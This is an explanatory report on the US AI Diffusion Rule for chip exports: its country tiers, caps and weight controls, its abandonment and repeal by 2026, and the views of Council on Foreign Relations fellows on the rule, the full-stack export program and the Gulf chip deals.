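# What Council on Foreign Relations fellows said about the AI Diffusion Rule

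## What did the AI Diffusion Rule do, and what became of it?

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was a US regulation that limited how many advanced AI chips companies could ship to different countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and companies never had to comply with its main limits. BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

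Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) began writing about the rule on the day of its release. CFR is a US think tank and membership organization, founded in 1921, that studies foreign policy and publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. It takes no institutional positions, so it has none on the rule, on the chip deals with Gulf states that followed the rule's abandonment, or on chip sales to China. According to a notice on CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025), the views in its blog posts are those of the fellows and staff who write them.

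Washington tries to control AI through chips because they are the part of AI it can most easily count and stop. Ideas and software cross borders over the internet, but a developer needs thousands of specialized chips to train a leading model. US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones, and the factories in Taiwan that make them rely on American technology. Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with US technology or software, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can need a US license even if it never enters the United States.

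BIS has used this authority to restrict China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes controls that have widened unevenly and aim to deny Chinese companies the computing power for frontier models. But controls on China leave a gap, because a buyer in a third country can import chips legally and then pass them on to China, a practice known as diversion. The Diffusion Rule tried to close this gap by covering the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from another Washington think tank, says the rule governed who could import advanced chips, how many, where they could use them and under what security conditions.

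### Three groups of countries

The rule set a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions that were broad for some countries and narrow for others. Commentators call these groups of countries tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 close partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). A company headquartered in one of these places could import unlimited chips there without a license after signing a one-time certificate about how it would use them. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. BIS would deny license applications for these places by default. Tier 2 consisted of all other countries, about 150 of them, including India,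 Brazil, Poland, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states.

Sources give tier 1 either 18 or 19 members, depending on whether they count the United States. The regulation's own list has 19 entries, including the United States, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* also counts 19 low-risk destinations, along with 25 embargoed ones. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counts 18 allies and partners.

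The rule treated companies according to their home country as well as where they operated. A Brazilian company that built a data center in Germany could not use Germany's exemption, and the presumption of denial for tier 3 applied to Chinese companies anywhere in the world.

### How many chips a tier 2 buyer could import

The rule set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, rather than in numbers of chips. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models at the time, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing the rule's limits by that figure gives the chip counts that officials and journalists usually cite.

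| Route into a tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases without a license | 26.9 million per buyer per calendar year | about 1,700 |
| Licensed purchases, all ordinary buyers in the country together | 790 million in total for 2025–2027 | about 50,000 |
| The same, where the government has signed an agreement with Washington | up to 1,580 million | up to about 100,000 |
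| National validated end user | 5,064 million per company per country by 2027 | about 320,000 |

According to the White House, the small-purchase exemption covered the great majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. The regulation gave each buyer a yearly allowance of 1,700 chips across all sellers, and a parent company shared one allowance with its subsidiaries. This was stricter than the fact sheet's description of an exemption for orders of a certain size. Chips bought under the exemption did not count toward the country's limit.

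A buyer needed a license to go above 1,700 chips. BIS would presume approval until the buyer's country had reached 50,000 chips, and after that its policy was to deny. The country limit was cumulative over three years, and more powerful chips counted for more toward it. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country that bought only B200s would have reached its limit at about 22,000 chips.

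A company could avoid the country limit by becoming a validated end user, which meant that BIS had checked its security and approved it in advance. The rule offered two versions of this status. A company from any country outside tier 3 could become a national validated end user, but it had to apply separately for each country where it wanted to operate. Its allowance grew every quarter, from about 40,000 H100-class chips in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that these chips did not count against the country's limit.

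Suppose a Brazilian cloud company wanted to build a large AI data center at home. With no special status, it could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, or 5,100 from 2025 through 2027. To import more, it would need licenses and would have to compete with every other ordinary buyer in Brazil for the same 50,000 chips. As a national validated end user, it could have built up 320,000 chips by 2027, more than six times the allowance for all of Brazil's ordinary buyers combined.

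The status came with heavy conditions. The company's data centers had to meet the cybersecurity standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. They also needed windowless server rooms and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system. The company had to remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain, report its chip inventory to BIS twice a year and provide a list of its customers. It also had to explain how it could verify that the chips were still in Brazil, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers. The text is not quite consistent on the role of governments. One paragraph requires an agreement between the two governments for national status, while another only allows Washington to seek assurances first.

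Universal validated end user status was for companies headquartered in tier 1, and in practice it mattered most to the large American cloud providers. A company with this status could build data centers anywhere outside tier 3 without individual licenses, but it could put no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside tier 1 and no more than 7 percent in any one tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

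Under these percentages, a single American provider of that size could have placed more chips in Brazil than all of Brazil's ordinary buyers could have imported under license. This favored American companies as the builders of other countries' data centers, and the White House openly wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails."

### Controls on model weights

The rule also added a new kind of export control, on model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a limit on chips does little good if a rival can copy them.

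BIS required a license to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations. Performing that many operations would take 50,000 H100 chips roughly two months at typical efficiency. Companies from tier 1 countries could hold such weights abroad without a license if they stored them in a secure facility outside tier 3. BIS would by default deny license applications from all other companies.

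The control did not apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the rule left developers free to publish weights. A closed model was also exempt if training it had taken less computation than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold for closed models would have risen as open models improved. This exemption presumably existed because there is little point in guarding a model when an equally good one is free online.

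Without BIS's permission, a validated end user also could not train a model above the threshold outside tier 1, or rent computing power to a company from outside tier 1 for that purpose. It could still run existing models for customers, so a data center in Brazil could serve a frontier model to Brazilian users but could not train one without permission.

### From publication to repeal

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, the day BIS released it, and was published in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, on January 15. BIS gave companies 120 days from publication, until May 15, to comply, and a year to meet the most demanding security standards.

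On May 13, 2025, before the rule's first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The older controls on chips for China stayed in place. Commerce issued guidance with the announcement, which Mondaq took as a sign that the administration meant to enforce those controls aggressively.

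A press release cannot repeal a regulation, however, and the formal repeal took another year and a half. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a rule for review, with the stated purpose of rescinding portions of the Diffusion Rule and setting up a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. BIS had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. Chris McGuire, a CFR senior fellow, was correct when he said that month that the Diffusion Rule was still technically on the books and that nothing had replaced it.

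Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to submit it to Congress before it took effect, which Commerce had not done. On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded that the decision was a rule, because Commerce had told its staff to disregard the regulation for everyone, which in effect suspended it. In a note on GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury warned its clients that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The government has five years to pursue export violations, so a company that had relied on the press release could not be entirely sure it was safe.

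BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule through an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The new rule mainly concerns remote access to chips, and BIS (2026) did not mention the Diffusion Rule in its press release. The deletions include the country limits, the small-purchase exemption, the validated end user program for data centers and the control on model weights, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter that welcomes the change (Gayed, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the two surviving parts are a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. McGuire's description is therefore out of date. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that BIS's notice describes the Diffusion Rule as never enforced.

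The current rules are narrower. BIS restored the license requirements that had applied before 2025 to certain groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Most other tier 2 countries no longer face a general license requirement. The Brazilian cloud company from the earlier example would now need a license for advanced chips and would have no guaranteed number of them. An American company building in Brazil would generally not need a license as long as its supplier reported the shipments.

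The new rule is tougher than the old controls on rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy certain chips could therefore use them in a foreign data center. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centers that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

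## Did CFR fellows think the rule should be kept, fixed or replaced?

No CFR fellow appears to have defended the AI Diffusion Rule as written. McGuire came closest. He supported its aim of keeping the world's large AI data centers under trusted control, and criticized the Trump administration for dropping the rule without replacing it. Other fellows said little about the rule itself and wrote mostly about what might replace it, especially in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. CFR published its fullest assessment of the rule on the day the rule was released, before anyone knew whether the new administration would keep it.

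### The January 2025 assessment

CFR published that assessment on January 13, 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. The byline reads only "experts and staff," but a closing note says the author does not speak for the Defense Department, which suggests a single writer with some tie to the department.

The author thought the rule was meant to help US companies lead in foreign AI markets by reducing export bureaucracy, and to restrict China's access to the most advanced American technology. The author also explained that officials chose the seemingly arbitrary allowance for national validated end users so that a company in a tier 2 country could train a model about twelve months, or one generation, behind the most advanced in the world. Tier 2 countries could therefore have had modern AI, while the United States and its closest allies kept their lead.

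Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the US software and cloud company Oracle, raised the most serious industry objection in the post. He argued that the chip caps were so low that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, could take over markets that American suppliers could no longer fully serve, with help from Chinese subsidies, as had happened in 5G mobile networks. Glueck also thought that validated end users faced too many reporting requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, complained that the government had consulted industry too little and was issuing a major policy during a presidential transition.

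Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sounded more comfortable and believed that Microsoft could meet the security standards for universal status. The company was already working with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. His view is weak evidence that the rule was good policy, because a company that can already meet strict standards may benefit when its competitors cannot. *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), a commentary from another think tank, Brookings, predicted this problem, saying that the few approved American companies would grow close to their regulators and press for rules that protected their position, while newcomers would struggle to get in.

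### How the forecast turned out

The CFR post did not recommend keeping or dropping the rule, but it described what the Trump administration might do. Officials who cared most about slowing China might keep it, and those who cared more about industry's complaints might repeal or amend it. The administration might also drop the controls on chips and data centers but keep the restrictions on renting computing power through the cloud. According to the post, those restrictions closed a loophole that had let ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, legally rent American chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

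In May 2025 the administration stopped enforcing the entire rule, including its cloud provisions. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the Commerce Department still planned to warn the public about the possible consequences of letting US chips train Chinese models. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS based its warning on existing catch-all controls, which apply when a company knows that its products will be used for certain prohibited purposes. This approach left ordinary commercial training unrestricted.

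A year and a half later, the forecast broadly came true. In November 2026, BIS repealed the chip caps and, in the same document, restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips. The new restriction works differently from the old one. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* explains that the Diffusion Rule relied on its control on AI models. Under that rule, BIS presumed that certain cloud services for Chinese AI developers would lead to the illegal export of a controlled model, which effectively barred cloud companies from providing those services.

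The November 2026 rule applies earlier, when someone ships chips to the data center. According to Morrison Foerster, it can also require a license if a data center starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies after importing its chips. BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites.

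The administration split the rule in this way unintentionally, amid a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of restricting chip exports to Megaspeed too late. BIS, which is part of Commerce, said in its press release that the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

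### What the rule's abandonment left open

McGuire complained mainly about the period between those two decisions. In March 2026 he debated export controls with a colleague, Mallaby, in the CFR podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. McGuire pointed out that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. The Trump administration had dropped the restrictions Biden introduced on this late in his term and had not replaced them.

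Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow for international economics, had supported the original chip controls in 2022 but had since begun to doubt them. He asked whether the loophole was bigger than the part of the controls that worked. McGuire thought it now was, given how capable AI had become. He said someone might once have tolerated the loophole because a Chinese company that rents American chips can lose access at any moment. A ban on selling chips, by contrast, takes years to have its full effect, because buyers keep the chips they already have. Mallaby replied that a cloud company cannot cut off Chinese customers if it does not know which accounts are theirs, and McGuire conceded that this was complicated.

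McGuire had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council for almost three years, so he was partly defending his own side's work. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), also a Washington think tank, read the law the same way, calling such rentals "perfectly legal" even in data centers inside the United States. It found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries. Large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the resulting computing power on five- to seven-year contracts.

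It is less clear how much of this the Diffusion Rule would have stopped. Carnegie described the rule's steps on cloud access as limited. They applied only to training above a computing threshold, so a Chinese company could still have rented American chips to train smaller models. Keeping the rule would have narrowed the gap McGuire described but not closed it.

The lack of a replacement also caused confusion about older controls. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) says exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. BIS did not confirm that it did until May 31, 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*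 (2026) reports that companies may have sold Nvidia's best chips to Chinese buyers outside China in the meantime. There are no official figures on how many. McGuire called the issue a significant national security concern, according to the news site JBizNews' *U.S. Moves to Block Advanced AI Chips From Reaching Chinese Firms Abroad*.

The November 2026 rule addresses much of McGuire's criticism, but it does not appear to stop DeepSeek from renting chips that never leave the United States, which was his own example. BIS says the rule targets remote computing that involves data centers in third countries, and the license requirement applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Congress may have to pass a law to close that gap. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and Tang reports that it has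 passed the House.

### Exporting the full stack instead

The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, two months after it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The plan proposed a program for full-stack exports, which means selling chips, software, training and financing abroad as one package. This was the closest thing to a replacement that CFR's experts could assess. Brandt, Duffy and colleagues each gave a short verdict on the plan in *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*.

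Jonathan Hillman, a senior fellow for geoeconomics, liked the proposal because it copied what makes Chinese companies successful abroad. He argued that Huawei keeps winning foreign customers despite security concerns because it offers a complete package, the most important part of which is financing. He wanted the program to concentrate on emerging markets, because Chinese companies have made their deepest inroads there and nobody else is offering anything in some smaller developing economies. He also worried that involving so many government agencies would make the plan slow to carry out.

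Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, who is not a CFR fellow, gave another reason to favor such packages on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Egan and colleagues, 2025). She said many foreign governments care less about having the most advanced AI than about useful applications in areas such as health. If so, the Diffusion Rule's focus on the largest clusters of chips did little to meet the demand that Chinese companies were trying to serve.

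Kat Duffy, a senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy, expected government support for full-stack exports to be controversial but thought it would help American companies compete with heavily subsidized Chinese products. Duffy objected that the plan treated even longstanding allies as "mere markets to be captured," at a time when India and the European Union were trying to depend less on foreign technology, whether American or Chinese. The administration had also fired State Department staff with technological expertise and was withdrawing from international bodies such as UNESCO, where it might have built support.

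Many countries had made a similar complaint about the Diffusion Rule's tiers. Full-stack exports remove the tiers but still depend on governments building their AI on American technology. Duffy's criticism suggests that a friendlier export policy would not be enough if partners doubted American intentions.

Jessica Brandt, a senior fellow for technology and national security, warned about the theft of AI models, which neither chip caps nor export packages prevent. Spending billions on data centers and tightening chip controls "will do little good," Brandt wrote, if China or another competitor can steal the finished models. The Action Plan promised to help companies defend themselves against hackers and disloyal insiders but gave few details. Brandt suggested that the government share intelligence about threats with AI companies and give them incentives to develop models securely. On the Frazier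 and colleagues podcast, Brandt added that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could lead work on a common framework for AI security.

The Diffusion Rule's security standards and its control on model weights had gone some way toward this, but neither would have protected an American laboratory from a hacker who broke into its systems in the United States. McGuire described another way to gain from a model without buying the chips to build it. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. McGuire argued that distillation makes it more important to tighten the other controls, because it helps with only part of training.

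The full-stack program went ahead. On March 16, 2026, the Commerce Department invited groups of US companies to propose packages, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The paper describes the program as aimed at global markets, which is broader than the focus on emerging markets that Hillman wanted. Because the program covers only what Washington will help companies sell, it replaced the half of the Diffusion Rule that promoted American technology and left the other half, deciding who should be refused chips, to separate rules.

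### Would the caps have helped Huawei?

Glueck's warning about Huawei was the main argument against the caps. The warning depended on Huawei having enough good chips to sell, and there are strong reasons to doubt that it did. According to the CFR post, critics of the argument said that Huawei had struggled to make powerful AI chips at scale. McGuire later estimated that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

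The comparison with 5G is also weaker than it looks, because Huawei was spreading its 5G equipment around the world while it could still get chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. McGuire told Mallaby that the first Trump administration cut off that supply in 2020 to stop the expansion. The US government has since also tried to make buying Huawei's AI chips legally risky. Nextgov reports that on the day Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls.

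The caps would also have affected some countries much more than others. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), 50,000 chips would have covered much of the commercial demand in most tier 2 countries, but India would probably have reached its limit quickly. The small developing economies where Hillman saw Huawei doing best are the least likely to need 50,000 advanced chips. If Huawei wins there because it offers financing and a complete system, lifting the cap would change little. Glueck's argument is therefore strongest for large markets such as India and Brazil.

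The Brookings commentary makes a longer-term version of the argument that is harder to answer. It predicts that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would respond to the caps by investing in supply chains beyond the reach of US law and building closer technology ties with China. American companies would then lose sales that pay for their next generation of chips. Huawei's low output today does not refute the prediction, which concerns what other countries would build over a decade. Nobody can test it against experience, because the caps never applied. Duffy observed that India and the European Union wanted more independence even after the administration had dropped the rule, which suggests that the caps were at most one cause among several.

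### Where this left CFR's writers

Brookings published a call to shelve the rule and start again. The 2025 article from the Carnegie Endowment argued for keeping the tiers and repairing them. It proposed moving Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole European Union into the most trusted group, giving India a higher cap, and dropping the 7 percent limit on cloud companies' computing power in any one tier 2 country. It was stricter than the Biden administration on purchases without a license, proposing to cut the yearly allowance from 1,700 chips to about 300 because a buyer could set up several shell companies and claim the allowance for each.

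CFR's fellows did not propose fixes in this much detail. McGuire came closest to Carnegie's position because he also wanted worldwide rules on who may run large AI data centers. Hillman and Duffy shared Brookings' interest in getting more American technology into foreign markets, but their comments on the Action Plan did not include Brookings' argument against chip limits.

Carnegie's strongest argument for a worldwide rule was that smugglers move to countries without controls. After Washington put controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. In its article, Carnegie warned that if BIS restricted Southeast Asia next, the trade might shift to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America, and BIS would have to add more countries. BIS is now extending its controls country by country, much as Carnegie expected. It added four Southeast Asian countries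 and Brazil in November 2026, though this does not prove that smugglers had already reached Brazil.

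## What did CFR writers make of the chip deals with Gulf states?

CFR's writers disagreed about the Gulf chip deals. Michael Froman, CFR's president, saw them as a gamble that might or might not strengthen the United States. Steven Cook, a senior fellow for Middle East and Africa studies, expected little resistance as long as Washington got assurances about China. McGuire became a sharp critic in 2026, after Iranian drones hit data centers in the Gulf. All three were mostly judging plans, because public records account for only a small part of the chips promised in May 2025.

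### The deals and the caps

President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) the same week the Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule. Humain, a new AI company backed by the Saudi state, agreed to buy a first batch of 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president announced plans for a data center campus that would draw five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42 would lead the group of Emirati and American companies building it.

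The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) is an official source for the campus's planned size and its first stage of one gigawatt, but the best-known chip numbers came from press reports. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, a preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would have received 20 percent of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would have received the rest.

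These numbers are easier to compare with the Diffusion Rule's limits when converted into H100s. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, count one GB200, a Blackwell chip, as about 2.5 H100s. The table uses that ratio for all the deals, so it slightly understates those involving the newer GB300. It also includes the export licenses that followed in November 2025.

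| Deal | Source of the figure | Nvidia chips | In H100s | Relevant limit in the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first batch | Saudi announcement | 18,000 | about 45,000 | 50,000 through 2027 for all of a country's ordinary buyers |
| G42's share of the UAE plan | Press reports | 100,000 a year | about 250,000 a year | 320,000 in total by 2027 for a national validated end user |
| American companies' share of the UAE plan | Press reports | 400,000 a year | about 1 million a year | 7 percent of each company's computing power |
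| Licenses of November 2025 | Official | up to 35,000 each for G42 and Humain | about 87,500 each | 320,000 in total by 2027 for a national validated end user |

Under the rule, Humain's first batch alone would have used up most of Saudi Arabia's allowance for ordinary buyers, and G42 would have exceeded even the limit for validated companies in its second year. American companies would have had higher limits. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that the largest could each have placed more than 320,000 H100s in a single Gulf state by 2027. Three of them together could have installed about a million over the life of the rule, roughly what the reported plan would have sent them every year.

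The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a large buildout in the Gulf, but a slower one with less of it under Emirati control. An unnamed administration official quoted by Just Security, an online law and policy journal, said that because of the G42 deal, the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 could be in the UAE instead of the United States.

### Froman's column

Froman, who is not a CFR fellow, wrote about the deals in June 2025 in his weekly column, *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy*.

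Froman thought the deals might change the logic of US strategy toward China. During the Cold War, the United States relied heavily on nonproliferation, especially of nuclear weapons, to keep new competitors from emerging. Now it was trying to spread its own technology and keep Chinese technology out. This contrast is a little too sharp, because Washington also exported civilian nuclear reactors then in return for safeguards against military use. The Gulf deals look more like that bargain, if their safeguards are real.

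Froman's practical argument began with the trouble American companies have getting permits for new data centers and enough grid power to run them. The Gulf states lack chip designers and AI talent, but they have plenty of energy and capital, and their regulators are accommodating. He therefore expected them to be able to build on a huge scale, and thought the question was "using whose technology—American or Chinese—and on what terms."

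China was a weaker alternative than this suggests, because its manufacturers could make so few good chips. As Lawfare points out, that gave Washington leverage to demand better terms.

Froman warned that buyers might smuggle chips onward and that authoritarian governments might use the technology for malign purposes. Chinese companies had already used shell companies to rent American chips in Southeast Asia. He ended by asking, without answering, whether spreading such powerful technology would bind its foreign users to the United States and how it would affect the global balance of power.

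Froman wrongly wrote in the column that the administration had made the imports possible by scrapping a Biden "executive order." The Diffusion Rule was a BIS regulation, which a president cannot revoke with a signature. Dropping the rule was also not enough to allow the chip sales. Older Biden-era rules still required government approval for every chip sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

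Cook was more relaxed about the chips. At a media briefing quoted in CFR's *Trump Wraps Gulf Tour* (2025), he said he did not see much resistance to sending advanced chips, as long as Washington got "some sort of assurances" about China. Before the tour, in *Trump's Persian Gulf Visit*, he had described an exchange of American security for Gulf investment and predicted that some of the deals would never happen.

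### The Microsoft-G42 precedent

Washington had already obtained assurances of this kind from G42. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the company. American intelligence agencies were worried about G42's Chinese connections, and the Biden administration held up the investment until G42 made several concessions. One was a promise to remove Huawei equipment from its networks, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2025). G42 also sold its investments in Chinese companies such as ByteDance.

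Supporters of chip exports take the arrangement as proof that American technology can pull a company away from China. A 2024 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued that "rolling the dice" on such partnerships could be critical to American dominance. Skeptics point to G42's Chinese investments, which Lawfare reports later passed to a new fund controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42. Froman cited the arrangement as one reason for concern because it showed how important Huawei had been to G42 before Washington intervened.

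The arrangement is good evidence that Washington could change what equipment G42 used, but much weaker evidence that the UAE reduced its stake in Chinese AI. G42 made its concessions because it wanted something Washington could still withhold. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the same leverage could enforce the new deals, since AI chips last only three to five years and buyers need new licenses to replace them.

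### Licenses and deliveries

The Commerce Department took until November 19, 2025, six months after the tour, to authorize G42 and Humain to buy chips. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, as Pietsch (2025) confirms in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

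Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, which is 2 percent of the planned Abu Dhabi campus's capacity. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year. Humain said on the day of the approvals that it planned to buy 600,000 (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The Diffusion Rule could have allowed everything these two licenses did if G42 and Humain had qualified as validated end users.

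Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size, according to Just Security, which attributes much of the delay to disputes within the US government. The Commerce Department had reportedly pressed the UAE to make the investments it had promised before approving sales.

On July 10, 2026, BIS largely removed the licensing obstacle for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows the Emirati government and approved companies to receive advanced chips without a license. Eastland and King report in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that the rule sets no limit on quantities. The approved companies are G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Saudi Arabia did not get the same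 treatment.

Under the rule, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to BIS to keep their approval. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. This partly follows advice from Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who thought large shipments would be safer if they went to joint ventures with American companies or their subsidiaries.

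Although access is easier, there is not yet a public record of large deliveries. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts of the campus as "expected" to start operating that year. Humain has a system running on chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it also announced plans for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, with large-scale installation beginning in mid-2027. These would use up to 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

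### What the war changed

Froman's column opened with the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, but he did not list an attack on the data centers among the risks. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. McGuire, the only one of six fellows to write about AI in CFR's *How the Iran War Ignited a Geoeconomic Firestorm* (2026), said the attacks were the first time any military had targeted commercial data centers.

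McGuire concluded that American AI companies should not rely on the Gulf to train or run their models. A single site can cost tens of billions of dollars, and Iran could destroy it with drones and missiles. He wanted the Commerce Department to weigh this danger when deciding on export licenses for large Gulf data centers. He still supported full-stack exports, but not if they led the United States to replace its dependence on Middle Eastern oil with dependence on the region's computing power.

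The war also weakened Froman's practical case. According to a Just Security article, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and about two years in the United States, so the UAE's advantage was already small. Under the article's assumptions of a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

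Gulf governments and their suppliers are still pursuing their AI plans. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that commentators were wrong to declare the region's AI ambitions dead. Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, reports that Nvidia said it remained committed, although the company has an obvious interest in saying so. However, Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that the UAE is replacing its single campus with smaller, hardened sites spread across a wider area. That should make the computing power harder to destroy in one attack, but it also suggests that McGuire's concern was justified.

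McGuire objected again when BIS loosened controls on exports to the UAE in July. He wrote on X that the country would become one of the world's most important AI computing hubs and "a backdoor for China." He was even more concerned that the exports would worsen a shortage of AI chips in the United States and slow construction there.

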